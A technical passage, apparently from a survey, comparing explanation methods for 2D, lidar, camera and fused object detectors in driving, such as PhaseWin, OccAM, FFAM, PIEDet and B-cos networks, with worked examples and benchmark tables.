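Suppose one patch covers the head of the woman at the kerb. With only this patch visible, the best candidate has an IoU of 0.5 and a score of 0.4, so the clue score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. With only this patch hidden, the best candidate has an IoU of 0.8 and a score of 0.5, so the collaboration score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.60. The total is 0.80. A patch on her legs might get 0.04 + 0.52 = 0.56. The search scores every patch this way and picks the highest-scoring one, here the head. It then scores the head together with each remaining patch, keeps the best pair, and continues until it has ranked all the patches.

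In the final map, the order of the patches is a better guide to their importance than their colours. A patch's colour shows its value, which is the previous patch's value minus the change in $F$ that the new patch caused. Suppose that her head has the value 0, her chest comes second and raises $F$ by 0.70, and her legs come third and raise it by 0.05. The chest then gets −0.70 and the legs get −0.75, so they look almost equally important, although the chest added 14 times as much.

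Chen and colleagues tested the method on correct detections by Grounding DINO, up to five for each of COCO's 80 classes. The insertion score was 0.546, compared with 0.441 for D-RISE and 0.310 for ODAM. Most of the advantage over D-RISE was in the class score, which alone gave an insertion of 0.620 compared with 0.508. Measured by the IoU of the box, insertion was 0.858 compared with 0.840. Florence-2 outputs no confidence scores, so the search had to rely on IoU alone. There, the method improved insertion only slightly over D-RISE, from 0.748 to 0.776, but halved the deletion score from 0.097 to 0.048.

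With only the clue score in its formula, Visual Precision Search reached 0.537 on insertion for Grounding DINO but a poor 0.080 on deletion. With only the collaboration score, deletion improved to 0.038 but insertion fell to 0.363. Each half of the formula improves one of the two results because it measures nearly the same thing as that test. The method therefore optimises almost exactly what insertion and deletion measure, which makes it less surprising that it beat methods with a different aim.

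Chen and colleagues also offered a mathematical guarantee. If $F$ has diminishing returns, meaning that a patch never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set within it, this step-by-step search reaches at least 63% of the best possible value. *PhaseWin* proves that $F$ cannot have this property except in a trivial case. Adding a patch $e$ first changes $F$ by $g(\{e\}) - g(\varnothing) + g(V) - g(V \setminus \{e\})$, and adding it last changes $F$ by the same amount. With diminishing returns, its contribution would then have to be the same at every point in between, so no patch could depend on any other. But the collaboration score exists because some patches matter only in combination. The guarantee therefore does not hold, but this does not affect the measured scores.

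### Cutting the number of runs

A search over $n$ patches first tests $n$ sets, then $n - 1$, and so on, for a total of $n(n + 1)/2$ sets. Each set requires two runs of the detector, one with only the set's patches visible and one with them hidden. With 100 patches, explaining a single box requires 10,100 runs.

PhaseWin needs fewer runs because it doesn't test every patch at every step. It starts by scanning all remaining patches once and accepting the best. It puts patches with gains close to the best into a pool of candidates, drops those with almost no gain, and sets the rest aside for the next scan. It then retests only a few leading candidates at a time and accepts them one after another. When their gains fall too far below the reference set by earlier choices, it returns to the patches it set aside and starts a new phase.

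The results for Grounding DINO on COCO show what this saves and what it costs:

| Method | Detector runs | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODAM | 1, plus a backward pass | 0.310 | 0.052 |
| D-RISE | 5,000 for all boxes | 0.441 | 0.040 |
| Visual Precision Search, 100 patches | 10,100 per box | 0.546 | 0.038 |
| Visual Precision Search, 50 patches | 2,549 per box | 0.520 | 0.038 |
| PhaseWin, 100 patches | 2,853 per box | 0.514 | 0.041 |
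| PhaseWin, 50 patches | 537 per box | 0.479 | 0.042 |

With 50 patches, PhaseWin has a better insertion score than D-RISE after about a ninth as many runs, though its deletion score is slightly worse. The full search with 50 patches needs fewer runs than PhaseWin with 100 and does better on both scores, including on rare object classes from LVIS, a dataset with over 1,200 categories. With a budget of about 2,500 runs, an engineer would therefore get better results from the full search with larger patches than from PhaseWin with smaller ones.

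*PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025), the first version of this work, also compared the maps by eye. Both searches traced wrong predictions to the same misleading regions. PhaseWin has its own guarantees, but they depend on assumptions about how evidence accumulates in the network.

Counting runs per box understates the computation PhaseWin would need in traffic, because it needs a new search for each detection, whereas D-RISE explains all of them with one set of masks. For a street scene with 20 detections, PhaseWin with 50 patches would need about 10,700 runs, more than twice as many as D-RISE. The full search with 100 patches would need 202,000. At YOLOv3's 14 milliseconds per run, PhaseWin would take 7.5 seconds for one pedestrian and two and a half minutes for all 20 objects.

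### Which method suits which detector?

| | Masking (D-RISE) | Gradients (ODAM) | Region search (PhaseWin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Inputs and outputs | Inside of the network | Inputs and outputs |
| Cost for 20 boxes | 5,000 runs | 0.2 seconds for 100 maps | About 10,700 runs |
| Class and box | Mixed in one map | Separate maps for class and each side | Mixed in one map |

A carmaker that buys a finished detector from a supplier and cannot look inside it can still use masking and region search, but these methods need more than the final list of boxes. D-RISE uses the full list of class probabilities for each candidate, and Visual Precision Search works best if the detector also returns its low-scoring candidates. Both methods would have less information if the detector returned only one label and one score per box, so a carmaker could ask for the additional outputs in the purchase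 contract. Both methods also accept any box that the engineer draws, including one around an object that the detector missed.

No method does best on every detector. ODAM beat D-RISE on FCOS. On Faster R-CNN, D-RISE had a better insertion score than ODAM, even with only 1,000 masks, and Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ beat both. On Grounding DINO, however, Spatial Sensitive Grad-CAM++ came last with a score of 0.211, behind ODAM at 0.310 and D-RISE at 0.441. Published rankings are therefore of little use for a detector that wasn't in the test, and engineers have to repeat the comparison on their own detector.

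ODAM is a sensible first choice for a conventional detector whose network is accessible, because it is fast and explains each side of the box. When the network is not accessible, D-RISE is still practical for crowded scenes, although newer methods have surpassed its 2020 results. PhaseWin is the better choice for such a detector when only one or two boxes matter, as in a crash investigation.

Almost all of these scores come from everyday photographs. COCO includes objects such as surfboards and teddy bears, and CrowdHuman shows crowds of people but no traffic. Of the methods described here, only EIVE was tested on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes filmed from a car.

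## How can a 3D detection be explained?

There is very little research on explaining 3D detections, but unlike most work on 2D detections, it has used driving data from the start. Researchers borrow ideas from the 2D work, such as hiding parts of the input or tracing gradients and attention, but must adapt each one to lidar scans or to several cameras at once.

### What is harder than in an image?

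Lidar points become sparser quickly with distance. If a scanner's beams are 0.2 degrees apart in both directions, neighbouring beams are 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 17.5 centimetres apart at 50 metres. A pedestrian 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide then returns about 700 points at 10 metres but only 28 at 50. Deleting 28 points would therefore remove about 4% of the near pedestrian's points but all of the distant one's.

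Deleting points can also produce a scan that no real scanner would record. When a van blocks the view of a car, the van's points replace the car's, whereas deleting the car's points leaves a hole with nothing in front of it. Training data contain few such holes, so the detector's output on a scan with one may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real scans.

A detector can also learn to use areas without lidar points, such as the shadow that an object leaves on the road behind it when it blocks the laser. An attribution for lidar assigns values to points, so it can mark the points around the shadow but not the shadow itself.

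There is also more to explain, because the detector may work out a 3D box's position, size and heading from different points.

### Thinning the scan at random

OccAM, the method from *OccAM's Laser*, explains a lidar detection by repeatedly deleting random parts of the scan. It needs only the detector's inputs and outputs. Schinagl and colleagues chose this approach partly because some detectors process the points in a way that prevents gradients from reaching those points.

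OccAM first groups the points into 20-centimetre voxels, then keeps or deletes all the points in a voxel together. Deleting points one at a time would take too many runs and would almost never remove a whole area, such as the side of a car. OccAM randomly shifts and rotates the voxel grid in every run, so the same points do not always share a voxel.

The probability of keeping a voxel depends on its distance $r$ from the scanner:

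$$P(r) = \frac{\lambda}{\rho(r)}$$

Here $\rho(r)$ is the average share of voxels around an object at distance $r$ that contain points, and $\lambda$ sets the overall level. In most of the experiments, $P$ was 0.15 at 25 metres. For example, if a car at 10 metres fills 200 voxels and OccAM keeps each with a probability of 0.1, about 20 remain. If a car at 50 metres fills only about 50 voxels but OccAM keeps each with a probability of 0.4, about 20 also remain. With one fixed probability, the detector would find nearly all the close cars and hardly any distant ones, and neither result would show which points mattered.

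The detector then processes the thinned scan, and OccAM compares the target box with every new box. As in D-RISE, the similarity is a product, and the best match counts:

$$s = \mathbb{1}_{\text{class}}\cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{overlap}}\cdot \tilde{c}\cdot \max(1-\Delta_{\text{pos}},\,0)\cdot \mathrm{IoU}_{\text{aligned}}\cdot \max(1-\Delta_{\text{heading}},\,0)$$

The first two factors are 1 if the boxes have the same class and overlap at all, and 0 otherwise. $\tilde{c}$ is the new confidence score. $\Delta_{\text{pos}}$ is the distance in metres between the boxes' centres, and $\Delta_{\text{heading}}$ is the difference in radians between their headings. OccAM calculates the IoU after giving both boxes the same centre and heading, so this factor compares only their sizes.

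For example, a new box around a pedestrian might have a score of 0.7, a centre 20 centimetres from the original, an aligned IoU of 0.9 and a heading that differs by 0.1 radians. Its similarity is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.45. If a box turns through 180 degrees, its similarity drops to 0, whereas its plain IoU would not change. This penalty suits cars, but a pedestrian's front and back look much alike in a few dozen points. If the heading flips, OccAM treats the pedestrian as lost, even though the detector still found a person in the right place.

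Finally, OccAM gives each point $j$ the average similarity over the runs in which it was present:

$$\psi_j = \frac{\sum_i S_i\,\omega_{ij}}{\sum_i \omega_{ij}}$$

$S_i$ is the best similarity in run $i$, and $\omega_{ij}$ is 1 if the point was kept in that run and 0 if not. Dividing by the number of runs is essential because distant points are kept more often than near ones.

Schinagl and colleagues used 3,000 runs per scan, which took about 50 seconds with PointPillars on an RTX 3090 graphics card. They explained every detection in the scan with the same runs. With 300 runs, which took 6 seconds, the maps were noisier but still showed the important regions.

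The woman stepping out between parked cars would be a difficult case for OccAM. She is close to the scanner, so OccAM keeps only a small share of her voxels, and she has few to begin with because the cars hide most of her. The detector would miss her in almost every run, so the map would show very little. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and recommend adjusting the keeping probability for such objects.

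The OccAM paper also argues that real scans often lose neighbouring points together, because one object blocks another. This reasonably justifies removing one group of neighbouring points, but at 25 metres OccAM deletes 85% of the occupied voxels, including those on the road and nearby objects. Its maps therefore show which points matter to a detector when the scan is very sparse. Using them to explain detections in a full scan assumes that the same points matter there.

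### Which points do lidar detectors use?

Schinagl and colleagues applied OccAM to several detectors trained on KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. For pedestrians, the head and shoulders mattered most in every design they compared.

For cars, the parts that mattered most depended on the detector's design. PointPillars relied heavily on licence plates, which reflect the laser strongly. When the researchers trained it without reflectivity values, it relied more on the edges of the car. SECOND, which runs 3D convolutions over occupied voxels, relied less on licence plates and more on the A-pillars, the posts on either side of the windscreen. PV-RCNN, which combines voxels with raw points, relied on the A-pillars most. PointPillars hardly used them, probably because its columns are too coarse for such thin structures.

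Because the similarity has separate factors, OccAM can also produce a map for each box property. PointPillars' estimate of a car's heading depended mainly on points on the roof, while the A-pillars mattered more for its estimate of the car's size.

The maps for wrong detections were easy to interpret. When PointPillars mistook a dumpster for a car, the map highlighted the dumpster's upper rear edge, which resembled a roof rail. PointPillars also labelled a trailer as a car, apparently because of the licence plate.

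PointPillars made some detections even though their boxes contained no points. In these cases, the maps highlighted the ground around distinctive gaps, so the model had apparently inferred the objects from their shadows. In a separate test, deleting every point inside the boxes did not reduce the confidence scores to zero. An engineer who looks only at the points on an object will therefore miss part of the evidence.

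### Reading the backbone instead

OccAM is too slow to explain every detection in a large dataset. *FFAM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a faster method that uses the features inside the detector. It needs one run of the detector, one backward pass and a matrix calculation.

The 3D backbone produces a list of numbers for each occupied voxel. FFAM (feature factorization activation map) stacks these lists into a matrix $F$ and approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

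$$F \approx HW, \qquad V_i = \sum_{j=1}^{64} H_{ij}$$

Each row of $W$ is a pattern that recurs across voxels. Liu and colleagues call these patterns concepts and say they typically correspond to parts such as wheels or car doors. The entry $H_{ij}$ is the strength of concept $j$ in voxel $i$, so $V_i$ is high where many concepts are strong. At this stage the map covers the whole scene.

To focus on one detection, FFAM adds up the absolute values of the numbers that describe it and computes the gradient of this sum, $\ell$, at each voxel:

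$$\omega_i = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial F_{ik}}\right|, \qquad M_i = \Phi(\omega)_i\,\Phi(V)_i$$

$\Phi$ rescales each map to a common range. For example, three voxels might lie on the target car's bumper, the road beside it and another car's bumper. If their rescaled concept values are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 and their gradients are 0.8, 0.5 and 0, multiplying them gives final values of 0.72, 0.05 and 0. The zero gradient removes the other car from the explanation, much as cell-by-cell multiplication does in ODAM. Each lidar point then receives a weighted average of the values of up to 16 nearby voxels.

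An engineer can also compute $\ell$ from a single number, such as the box's height, to get a map for that number alone. This is safer than the combined map, which adds gradients of positions in metres to gradients of a score between 0 and 1. But FFAM, like ODSmoothGrad, discards the sign of the gradient, so a map for height does not show whether the points make the box taller or shorter.

Liu and colleagues compared four methods on objects that SECOND had detected well in KITTI:

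| Measure | Grad-CAM | ODAM | OccAM | FFAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.335 | 0.134 | 0.286 | 0.071 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.797 | 0.885 | 0.863 | 0.907 |
| Pointing game | 0.093 | 0.901 | 0.946 | 0.991 |
| Share of heat inside the box | 0.021 | 0.633 | 0.023 | 0.664 |

FFAM also led on the Waymo Open Dataset with a different detector, CenterPoint. Its deletion score was 0.095, compared with 0.332 for Grad-CAM and 0.562 for OccAM (lower is better). Liu and colleagues attribute OccAM's poor score to the larger number of points in Waymo's scans, which random masks sample less thoroughly. They kept OccAM's standard settings, so more runs might have narrowed the gap.

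OccAM's 2.3% share of heat inside the box is misleadingly low. Each point's score is the average similarity over the runs that kept it, so even irrelevant points score above zero. Their heat adds up because a scan has far more background points than points on any one object. Subtracting the average similarity before computing the share would remove much of this background heat.

With the gradient alone, FFAM scored 0.082 on deletion and 0.909 on insertion. Spreading the values over nearby points and adding the concepts improved deletion slightly, to 0.071, but barely changed insertion, at 0.907. The share of heat inside the box rose from 57% to 66%. The concepts therefore mainly concentrate the map on the object, and most of the evidence about what the detector used comes from the gradient. A voxel in a road shadow may have few strong concepts, and FFAM would then reduce its heat even if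 the detection depended on it.

FFAM confirmed that heads and shoulders matter most for pedestrians. It also found that, for cars in KITTI, SECOND relied mainly on the four corners but used points at the top of the car to predict the box's height. OccAM had emphasised the roof and A-pillars for the same detector. The two methods' results agree more closely for pedestrians than for cars, so an engineer should not treat either car map as conclusive.

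Averaged maps for false detections looked much like those for correct ones, although the false detections had only about a third of the point density. A map with heat in all the expected places is therefore weak evidence that the box contains a real object.

### Maps for a whole class

You, Xu and Demetriou (2026), in *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack*, asked whether detectors rely on the same parts of an object from scene to scene. They used integrated gradients, which adds up gradients over a series of steps (here 25) between a baseline and the real input. They then aligned the objects' boxes, divided them into a 64 × 32 grid seen from above, and added up the attributions in each cell over many scenes.

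The study covered PointPillars and SECOND on KITTI (7,481 scenes) and nuScenes (34,149 samples). For cars, most of the positive evidence lay along the edges of the box. PointPillars' maps emphasised one corner, while SECOND's showed an L shape along two sides.

You and colleagues also tested whether these regions matter for robustness. Disturbing the regions marked by the maps made the detectors miss objects much more often than equally large disturbances chosen without the maps. To cause the same share of misses, they had to disturb 25 to 50% fewer regions. Maps from the other detector or dataset were at most five percentage points less effective than the detector's own. The detectors thus seem to share a weakness, since each bases much of its decision on a small, predictable part of the object.

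Some of this concentration comes from the scanner. A laser hits only the surfaces that face it, which for a nearby car are often two sides in an L shape. Adding up attributions also gives higher totals to cells with more points. Comparing the marked regions with the regions that contain the most points would help separate the two explanations. The car maps cover only cars 5 to 8 metres ahead, and the pedestrian maps only people within 20 metres, so they provide little evidence about sparse, distant objects.

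A class map helps a safety assessor see what the detector relies on in general, and helps a developer decide which parts to hide in training so that the detector learns to use others. It cannot explain why the detector missed one particular pedestrian. It also offers no speed advantage, since computing the attributions took about 52 seconds per scene on an older graphics card.

### Explaining depth from camera images

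A detector that uses only cameras has to infer distance. *Exploring Geometric Consistency for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2021) identifies an object's apparent size and its vertical position in the image as the two most relevant cues. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, mounted 1.5 metres above a flat road, the distance $z$ follows from either one:

$$z = \frac{1000\,H}{h} \qquad\text{or}\qquad z = \frac{1000 \times 1.5}{d}$$

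$H$ is the object's real height in metres, $h$ is its height in pixels, and $d$ is the number of pixels from the horizon down to the point where the object touches the ground. A woman 1.7 metres tall who appears 85 pixels tall is 20 metres away, and her feet are 75 pixels below the horizon. A child 1.1 metres tall also appears 85 pixels tall at 13 metres. A detector that relied on size and mistook the child for an adult would place the child 7 metres too far away. The position of the child's feet, 115 pixels below the horizon, would give the right distance, but a parked car may hide them.

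A saliency map for depth could help an engineer tell which cue the detector used. High saliency on both a pedestrian's head and feet would suggest that it used apparent size, while high saliency on the feet and the road around them would suggest that it used vertical position.

Separate maps for depth and size would still not be fully independent. *Unleashing the Power of Chain-of-Prediction for Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2025) examined the errors of MonoDETR, a single-camera detector, on KITTI. Depth errors had a correlation of 0.35 with size errors and 0.11 with heading errors. One reason may be that, by the first formula, a detector that overestimates an object's height will also overestimate its distance.

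### Attention across six cameras

*Explainable Multi-Camera 3D Object Detection with Transformer-Based Saliency Maps* (Beemelmanns, Zahr and Eckstein, 2023) studies SpatialDETR, a relative of DETR that turns images from six cameras into 3D boxes. Each output slot gathers information from all six images in six successive layers. As in EIVE, the saliency maps come from attention weights that the network already computes.

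For pedestrians, the slots attended mostly to the lower torso and legs, whereas lidar detectors relied on the head and shoulders. The legs show where a person touches the ground, which may be why they matter more when the detector has to infer depth. Each layer also attended to a different part of the body, so a map from the last layer alone leaves out much of the information from the earlier layers.

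Beemelmanns and colleagues compared five ways of making saliency maps on the nuScenes dataset. They masked the image regions with the highest values first and measured how quickly the overall detection score fell, then repeated the test starting with the lowest values. Taking the highest attention weight across all layers worked about as well as weighting the attention by its gradient, and it needed less time and memory. Using attention from only the last layer worked less well, but still better than a random map.

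However, their algorithms add up the maps of all detections above the score threshold before masking. The test therefore shows that the maps mark important parts of the scene, but not that the map for one pedestrian is specific to that pedestrian.

Attention weights can mislead for several reasons. A layer multiplies each weight by a value computed from the image and adds up the results. A region with a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1 contributes 0.06, while a region with a weight of 0.4 and a value of 2 contributes 0.8, but a map of the weights would make the first region look more important. The slots also exchange information, so one slot can receive evidence about a region through another slot without attending to the region directly. The same weights also serve the class, position, size and heading, so a raw attention map cannot show which of these a region affected.

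The maps are also coarse, and Beemelmanns and colleagues produced them only for detections above the threshold, which leaves out missed objects.

### Dividing credit between camera and lidar

Many detectors combine camera and lidar features, and an engineer may want to know which sensor was responsible for a box. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) object that how much such a network relies on each sensor is determined by learned weights, which nobody can query before deployment.

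The simplest test is to degrade one sensor's data and measure how much accuracy drops. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) reports that fused detectors lose much more accuracy when lidar data is reduced than when camera data is. *Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024) reports that this reliance on lidar can make fused detectors miss objects that only the camera could find, such as distant ones.

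These are averages over many objects. For a single detection, removing one sensor at a time can mislead when either sensor would have been enough on its own. Suppose a pedestrian scores 0.90 with both sensors, 0.80 with the camera alone, 0.85 with lidar alone and 0 with neither. Removing the camera lowers the score by 0.05 and removing lidar lowers it by 0.10, so the two drops together account for only 0.15 of the 0.90.

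The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, solves this by averaging each sensor's contribution over the orders in which the sensors could be added. The camera adds 0.80 if it comes first and 0.05 if it comes second, so its share is 0.425. Lidar's share is (0.85 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.475, and the two shares add up to 0.90. Two sensors need only four runs of the detector, though the number doubles with each added sensor. Deciding what "no camera" means is harder, because a black or grey image is still an input, and one that was rare in the detector's training data.

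*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that follows each sensor's contribution through the network. The method first runs the network normally and records how each nonlinear step behaved, for example whether each ReLU let its input through or set it to zero. It then freezes these settings, which makes the network linear, and sends the camera, lidar and constant parts through separately. The three results add up exactly to the original output.

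If a ReLU receives 3 from the camera, −1 from lidar and a constant of 0.5, the total is 2.5 and the ReLU passes it on unchanged. The frozen version passes on all three parts, including lidar's −1. Switching off the camera instead would make the total −0.5, so the ReLU would return zero and lidar's negative contribution would be lost.

To test the separation, Park and colleagues replaced one sensor's data with data from an unrelated scene. The other sensor's part did not change (correlation 1.00), but this follows from the method, because the settings are frozen and that sensor's data are the same. The replaced sensor's part should change completely. In the model with camera and lidar, its correlation with the old output fell to 0.09 for lidar but only to 0.44 for the camera. One possible reason is that the frozen settings, which both sensors helped to determine, still contain information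 about the original scene.

The method also leaves some credit unassigned. Park and colleagues found that the constant part could partly locate vehicles by itself, because it absorbs interactions between the sensors. Attention also makes credit harder to assign because it multiplies features. The product of (camera + lidar) and (camera + lidar) includes camera × lidar terms, which belong to neither sensor alone.

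They tested the method on nuScenes with networks that mark the area vehicles occupy in a view from above. These networks do not output 3D boxes, so the method still has to be shown to work on detections. Until then, an engineer with a two-sensor detector can reasonably start with four runs and a Shapley value, provided that the result does not change much with the choice of blank input.

### A very small field

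In 2022, Schinagl and colleagues called the explanation of lidar detectors a largely unexplored field, and in 2024 Liu and colleagues still described the research as quite limited. OccAM and FFAM remain the main methods for explaining a single lidar detection, and the attention maps of Beemelmanns and colleagues are among the few explanations for multi-camera detectors. In 2026, You and colleagues added class maps, but no new way to explain a single detection.

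Most related work does not explain individual 3D detections. *InfoCons* (2025) explains models that process point clouds, but its evaluation is mainly on classification. Kuznietsov, Schweickard and Peters (2024) used Shapley values to rank the object and scene properties associated with pedestrian detection errors in *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance*. This ranking can show a developer which conditions are difficult, but not which points produced a particular box.

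Some recent interpretability research on driving studies other models instead of separate detectors. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to end-to-end driving models. Sparse autoencoders split a network's internal activity into features that people may be able to name. *Interpreting Driving World Models with Spatial Block-Sparse Features* (2026) looks for such features in world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will develop. This work may eventually help explain the embeddings that newer cars pass to their planners, but an engineer who has to explain a misplaced 3D box today has only a few methods to choose from and almost no independent comparisons between them.

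## Can a detector be built to explain itself?

Rudin proposes networks whose own computation people can read, as an alternative to post hoc explanation. The main designs are prototype networks, B-cos networks and concept bottlenecks, which researchers developed for image classification. In a detector, the steps that locate each object and draw its box can undo much of what makes these designs readable.

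### Comparing image parts with learned examples

Rudin was one of the researchers who introduced ProtoPNet in 2019. It recognises a bird species by comparing parts of the picture with learned examples, called prototypes. The backbone turns the image into a grid of cells, each with a list of numbers. A prototype is a list of the same length, so the network can calculate the distance $d$ between a cell and a prototype and convert it into a similarity $s$. Feifel, Bonarens and Köster (2021), in *Reevaluating the Safety Impact of Inherent Interpretability on Deep Neural Networks*, built a pedestrian detector on this idea, with the following conversion:

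$$s = \log\frac{d+1}{d+0.0001}$$

A distance of 0.1 gives a similarity of 2.4, while a distance of 3 gives 0.29. ProtoPNet scores each class by adding up every prototype's highest similarity anywhere in the image, with a weight for each prototype and class. During training, it also replaces every prototype with the features of the closest patch in the training images. It can then show the user that patch as a reason for its classification, such as a wing that looks like the one in the new image.

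A detector needs more than the highest similarity in the image. If two pedestrians are in view, that value comes from only one of them, and it doesn't indicate where to draw a box. *ProtoP-OD* (Rath-Manakidis, Strothmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore moves the prototypes from the end of the network to a "prototype neck" between the backbone and the transformer of a DETR-type detector. The neck compares every grid cell with 300 prototypes, whose activations in each cell add up to 1. Only these activations reach the transformer, so the detector cannot use any information the prototypes leave out.

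Before training, Rath-Manakidis and colleagues assign each prototype to an object class. An additional loss rewards "person" prototypes for being active near the centre of a labelled person. If these prototypes account for 80% of the activation there, the loss is −log 0.8, or 0.22. At 20%, it is 1.61. The trained prototypes produce a coloured map of the image in which, for example, one prototype marks heads, another marks ties, and a third marks the gaps between people. To explain a single detection, they multiply these maps by the transformer's attention for that detection. The explanation can therefore distinguish two pedestrians, but it has the same weaknesses as attention maps.

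The maps can also mislead. The activations in every cell must add up to 1, so even road and sky have to activate some prototype, often one for a common class. In a version with 150 prototypes, one "person" prototype responded to both human torsos and background. Someone who saw its colour on an empty road might wrongly conclude that the detector had found a pedestrian. Users have to work out each prototype's meaning from examples, and the network before and after the neck remains opaque. The neck also required a single-scale feature map, a disadvantage when pedestrians appear at very different sizes.

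### One prototype per class at each scale

*PIEDet* keeps several scales. It modifies YOLOv8, a one-stage detector, by giving each object class one prototype on each of three grids, whose cells are 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide. Each grid also has a background prototype. The class score in a cell is

$$a^l_{k,i,j} = \langle z^l_{i,j},\, \hat p^l_k\rangle + b^l_k, \qquad S^l_{k,i,j} = \sigma(a^l_{k,i,j})$$

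Here $z^l_{i,j}$ is the list of features in cell $(i,j)$ of grid $l$, $\hat p^l_k$ is the prototype for class $k$ scaled to length 1, $b^l_k$ is a constant for that class, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. If the sum is 3.5 for a cell on the woman at the kerb and the constant is −1.5, then $a$ is 2 and the response $S$ is 0.88. A cell on the road with a sum of 0.2 gets a response of 0.21.

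This is very close to the last layer of an ordinary one-stage detector, which also multiplies the features by one list of weights per class and adds a constant. The main differences are in training, where PIEDet adds two losses. One keeps the prototypes of different classes from becoming similar, and the other rewards high responses in cells inside labelled boxes and low responses elsewhere. PIEDet's prototypes are less informative than ProtoPNet's, because each one stands for a whole class and has no training patch to show what it means.

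The finest grid learns from objects up to 32 pixels in size, the middle one from objects up to 128 pixels, and the coarsest from objects up to the full image height. The woman's box of 40 by 100 pixels therefore counts as a pedestrian on the two coarser grids. A cell counts as part of an object only if its centre lies at least half a cell width inside the box. For a distant pedestrian 10 pixels wide, this leaves a strip of 2 pixels on the finest grid, where the centres are 8 pixels apart. About three times out of four, no centre falls inside the strip, and this loss then treats the pedestrian as background. The ordinary detection loss still applies, but the rule may help explain why PIEDet improved by only 0.8 points on small objects in dark scenes, against 3.9 on large ones.

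Overall, accuracy rose on all three main test sets. The measure was mAP@0.5, which is average precision across classes, counting a box as correct if its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.5:

| Dataset | YOLOv8 | PIEDet | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExDark (photographs in low light) | 64.4 | 69.1 | 4.7 |
| RTTS (real haze, traffic classes) | 74.4 | 76.0 | 1.6 |
| VOC2012-FOG (artificial fog) | 58.9 | 63.7 | 4.8 |

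The gain on RTTS is the least certain. That test set has only 433 images, and the unmodified detector scores 74.6 in a second comparison in the same paper, which reduces the gain to 1.4 points. PIEDet also gained 4 points on clear photographs and ran slightly faster than YOLOv8.

To produce an explanation, PIEDet enlarges the responses for one class to the size of the image, averages them over the three grids, and rescales the result so that its highest value is 1. Because the published map covers a whole class, it highlights both pedestrians when two are in view, just as Grad-CAM did in the four-cell example, so it fails the requirement that an explanation concern one detection. The rescaling also makes weak responses look strong. Even if no cell in an empty street has a response above 0.1, the highest one still appears at full strength.

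An engineer could instead read the response of the single cell that produced a detection. But this would only repeat the class score, without showing which pixels shaped the cell's features. Those features depend on a wide area of the image, so a cell on the woman may respond strongly because of the crosswalk beneath her. The map would highlight her either way, because training rewards responses inside the labelled boxes.

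PIEDet's explanation also covers only the class. A separate branch of the network computes the bounding box, and PIEDet does not explain why the box's edges lie where they do.

PIEDet's maps did about as well as ODAM's in tests. On RTTS, PIEDet had a better insertion score for the class (0.101 against 0.090) and a slightly worse deletion score. It used about a ninth of ODAM's memory and 40% of its time. However, the test applied one map to all objects of a class, which removes ODAM's main advantage. The highest point of PIEDet's map lay on the object in only 16% of cases on RTTS, compared with 37% for D-RISE. This may be partly because a shared map can have its highest point on only one of several cars.

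### A network that becomes a weighted sum

B-cos networks change the basic calculation throughout the network. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs $x$ by weights $w$ and adds up the products. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, scale the weights to length 1 and reduce the output when the inputs and weights point in different directions:

$$\text{B-cos}(x;w) = \hat w^\top x \cdot |\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

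With $B = 2$, a cosine of 0.5 halves the output and a cosine of 1 leaves it unchanged. For any particular image, the cosines are just numbers, so they can be absorbed into the weights. Each layer then multiplies its input by a matrix $\tilde W$, and multiplying the matrices of all layers gives one matrix for the whole network:

$$f(x) = \tilde W_L \cdots \tilde W_2 \tilde W_1\, x = W(x)\,x$$

A tiny network with $B = 2$ and the inputs 3 and 4 shows how this works. The first layer has two units, with weights (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The first unit's weights point in the same direction as the input, so it returns its full weighted sum, 5. The second unit's weighted sum is 3, but its cosine with the input is 0.6, so it returns 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The output unit has weights (0.8, 0.6) and computes 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 1.8 = 5.08, which its cosine of 0.956 reduces to 4.86.

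Absorbing the cosines gives first-layer weights of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, 0), and output weights of (0.765, 0.574). Multiplying the two layers' weights gives a total weight of 0.803 for the first input and 0.612 for the second. The inputs contribute 0.803 × 3 = 2.41 and 0.612 × 4 = 2.45, which add up to the output of 4.86.

The sum is exact, but it holds only for this input. If the second input changes from 4 to 0, the output falls by 2.63 to 2.23, rather than by 2.45, because the cosines change as well. A contribution map of a pedestrian therefore shows exactly how the network added up the score, but gives only a rough estimate of how the score would change if her legs were covered.

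A network with ordinary ReLU units also becomes a weighted sum once its ReLUs are frozen. Park and colleagues used this to separate camera and lidar. But the sum usually includes constants that can't be assigned to any pixel, and the weights look like noise. Böhle and colleagues remove the constants from their convolutional networks. Training also makes the weights easier to read, because a B-cos unit reaches its highest output only when its weights match the input pattern. When drawn as a picture, the total weights for a class often resemble the object.

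In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested the explanations on grids of nine pictures from different classes. They measured how much of the positive attribution for a class fell on the picture of that class. The share was 90% for a B-cos version of ResNet-50, a common backbone. Integrated gradients, the method behind You and colleagues' class maps for lidar, reached 58% on the same network and 27% on an ordinary ResNet-50.

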